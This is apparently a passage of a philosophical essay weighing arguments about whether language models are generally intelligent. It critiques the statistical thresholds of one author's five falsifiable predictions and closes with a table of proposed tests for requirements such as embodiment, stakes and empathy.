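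Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers design language models to look intelligent, so it is circular to judge them by tests of whether they look intelligent. This is a strong point about conversation, because training for human approval is likely to make a model converse convincingly whether or not it is intelligent. The point is weaker for tasks such as coding, where an answer has to work. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

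### Two black boxes or one

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and machines. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes to judge by their outputs, but Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box. We don't fully know how it produces behaviour, and our idea of intelligence comes from it. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by predicting pieces of text. Vannacci argues that this explains the models' behaviour well enough without adding intelligence.

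The same behavior can be explained both by a mechanism and by an ability. A complete account of the electricity in a pocket calculator would explain why it displays 12, but the calculator would still have multiplied 3 by 4. If neuroscientists one day explain every human action by the firing of brain cells, people will still be intelligent. Vannacci's argument also works only if engineers know much more than they do, since they wrote the training procedure and not the rules it produced. Leon Bergen, who wrote the essay with Chen, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

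In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case for treating people and machines differently. He says that the source of an answer is relevant evidence. A good exam script is stronger evidence of ability if we know the student had no phone. This fits the likelihood rule, because a phone raises the chance that a weak student would do well. Likewise, if we know a model was trained on most of the internet, we should be less impressed when it gives a correct answer that is already online.

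Maudlin goes further and says that no output, however good, could establish intelligence by itself. A large enough look-up table could store a suitable reply to everything anyone might type, and no one would call the table intelligent. Maudlin admits that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but thinks that only the principle matters. The argument is right in principle, and it shows that intelligence can't simply mean producing the right outputs. But a table that nobody could build is not a plausible explanation of a real machine's success on new problems.

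### What would change their minds

If evidence for machine intelligence can accumulate, as Chen and colleagues say, then evidence against it must also be able to accumulate. They should become less confident if models kept failing, under equal conditions, at unfamiliar tasks that ordinary people manage. But they have decided in advance that many other failures don't count as evidence, including confident false statements, slow learning and the lack of a body or independent goals. They are right that a person could have some of these faults and still be intelligent, but a critic could reasonably ask them to name a few failures that would count.

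Quattrociocchi and colleagues list standards that a machine would meet if it kept its own goals over time, handled uncertainty sensibly and carried its skills into new fields without special tuning. They also hold that similar behaviour gives no insight into the underlying process, so they would presumably want evidence about the mechanism too, but they don't say what would be enough.

Vannacci would accept, as evidence of general intelligence, behaviour that the machine's known mechanism couldn't fully explain. A machine could meet that condition only if engineers had misunderstood how it worked, because its mechanism produces everything it does. Vannacci says artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but this test would never detect it.

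### Five predictions

Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, tried in July 2026 to make a sceptical theory testable. It lists 23 things that general intelligence requires, such as grounding, embodiment and a place in human institutions. They belong to different levels, and progress on one is not supposed to carry over to the others. Five predictions follow, each with a result that would disconfirm it:

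| Prediction | What would disconfirm it |
|---|---|
| Better grounding won't bring better reasoning about causes | A correlation above 0.7 between the two, across at least ten families of models in the same year |
| Passing on culture and working in institutions go together more closely than either does with causal reasoning | Causal reasoning is as closely related to passing on culture as working in institutions is, within a 95% confidence interval |
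| No single advance brings proportional gains in bodily and formal tasks | One model gains on both, within a factor of two, without special tuning |
| Training that aligns agents' incentives improves coordination | Ordinary training does as well in at least five repeated evaluations |
| No single innovation meets several requirements at once | Significant gains on three requirements at two or more levels, reviewed by two independent groups |

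Theories of this kind rarely give thresholds in advance, and it is welcome that this one does, but several of the thresholds don't work well. Ten models are too few for the first two tests. If the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of ten would show a correlation above 0.7 roughly one time in five. A measured correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.92, so very different relationships would be counted as equally close, disconfirming the second prediction by chance.

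Scores on the first test could also rise together even if neither ability helped the other, because a rich company can use different data to improve its model's grounding and causal reasoning at the same time. Training a model on grounding alone and then testing its causal reasoning would be more informative.

The third can mislead when scores are already near their maximum. If a model went from 96% to 98% in mathematics and from 20% to 60% in handling objects, the gains would be far from proportional, but only because mathematics had almost no room left to improve. The fourth is closer to a proper experiment, since it compares similar models that differ in one respect. Still, five runs could easily be too few for a real but modest advantage to reach statistical significance. Even if the special training did help, that wouldn't show that intelligence requires it.

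The last prediction seems the most vulnerable to contrary evidence. Training models to reason before they answer has improved their mathematics and their performance on stories about false beliefs, though it has made some of them less cooperative. Whether this counts against the prediction depends on whether such training is one innovation or several, and on which requirements the improvements fall under. Bakshi would need to settle both questions before anyone looked at the results.

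Bakshi illustrates the theory with results from the ARC tests. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first test in 2024, but similar models scored between single digits and about 20% on its successor. The designers of a new test choose tasks that current models find hard, so early scores are likely to be low whether or not the models lack something essential. Later scores are more informative, and on ARC-AGI-3 they rose from under 1% to 100% in about eight months.

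The predictions could also come true without supporting the theory they are meant to test. If bodily skill and formal reasoning do improve separately, that would be some evidence that a machine can reason formally without a body, contrary to what people who think reasoning needs a body expect. Bakshi could answer that general intelligence consists of all the requirements together, but that would make embodiment necessary by definition. Bakshi concedes that the case for necessity is weaker for embodiment and social intelligence than for grounding and causal reasoning.

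### Tests for each requirement

In the table below, each observation in favour of a requirement compares systems that differ only in whether they have the required feature, so that any difference in results can be attributed to it. All of the tests assume unseen tasks and equal conditions.

| Supposed requirement | An observation that would support it | An observation that would count against it |
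|---|---|---|
| **Body** | Systems with a real or simulated body learn to reason about unfamiliar situations, while matched systems keep failing however much text, video and online practice they get | A system that never had a body of either kind matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks |
| **Stakes** | Agents that can suffer permanent loss learn when to abandon a failing plan, and matched agents with the same feedback but nothing to lose don't | A system that failure cannot harm finishes long projects, and drops the pointless ones, as reliably as experienced people do |
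| **Empathy** | Two systems read people's feelings equally well, but only the one whose own state changes in response can teach or comfort them over several months | A system with no internal state that mirrors a patient's distress understands and looks after patients as well as good nurses do |
| **Sharing** | Systems that grew up working with partners can join a team of strangers, and matched systems that learned only from records cannot | A system that learned only from records fits into a new team, and helps a partner who can offer nothing in return, as well as a new human colleague does |
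| **Innovation** | Systems that only reuse known solutions keep failing at ordinary jobs when conditions change, and matched systems that can invent new ones succeed | A system that never produces a new solution handles ordinary jobs as well as most people do, even when conditions change |
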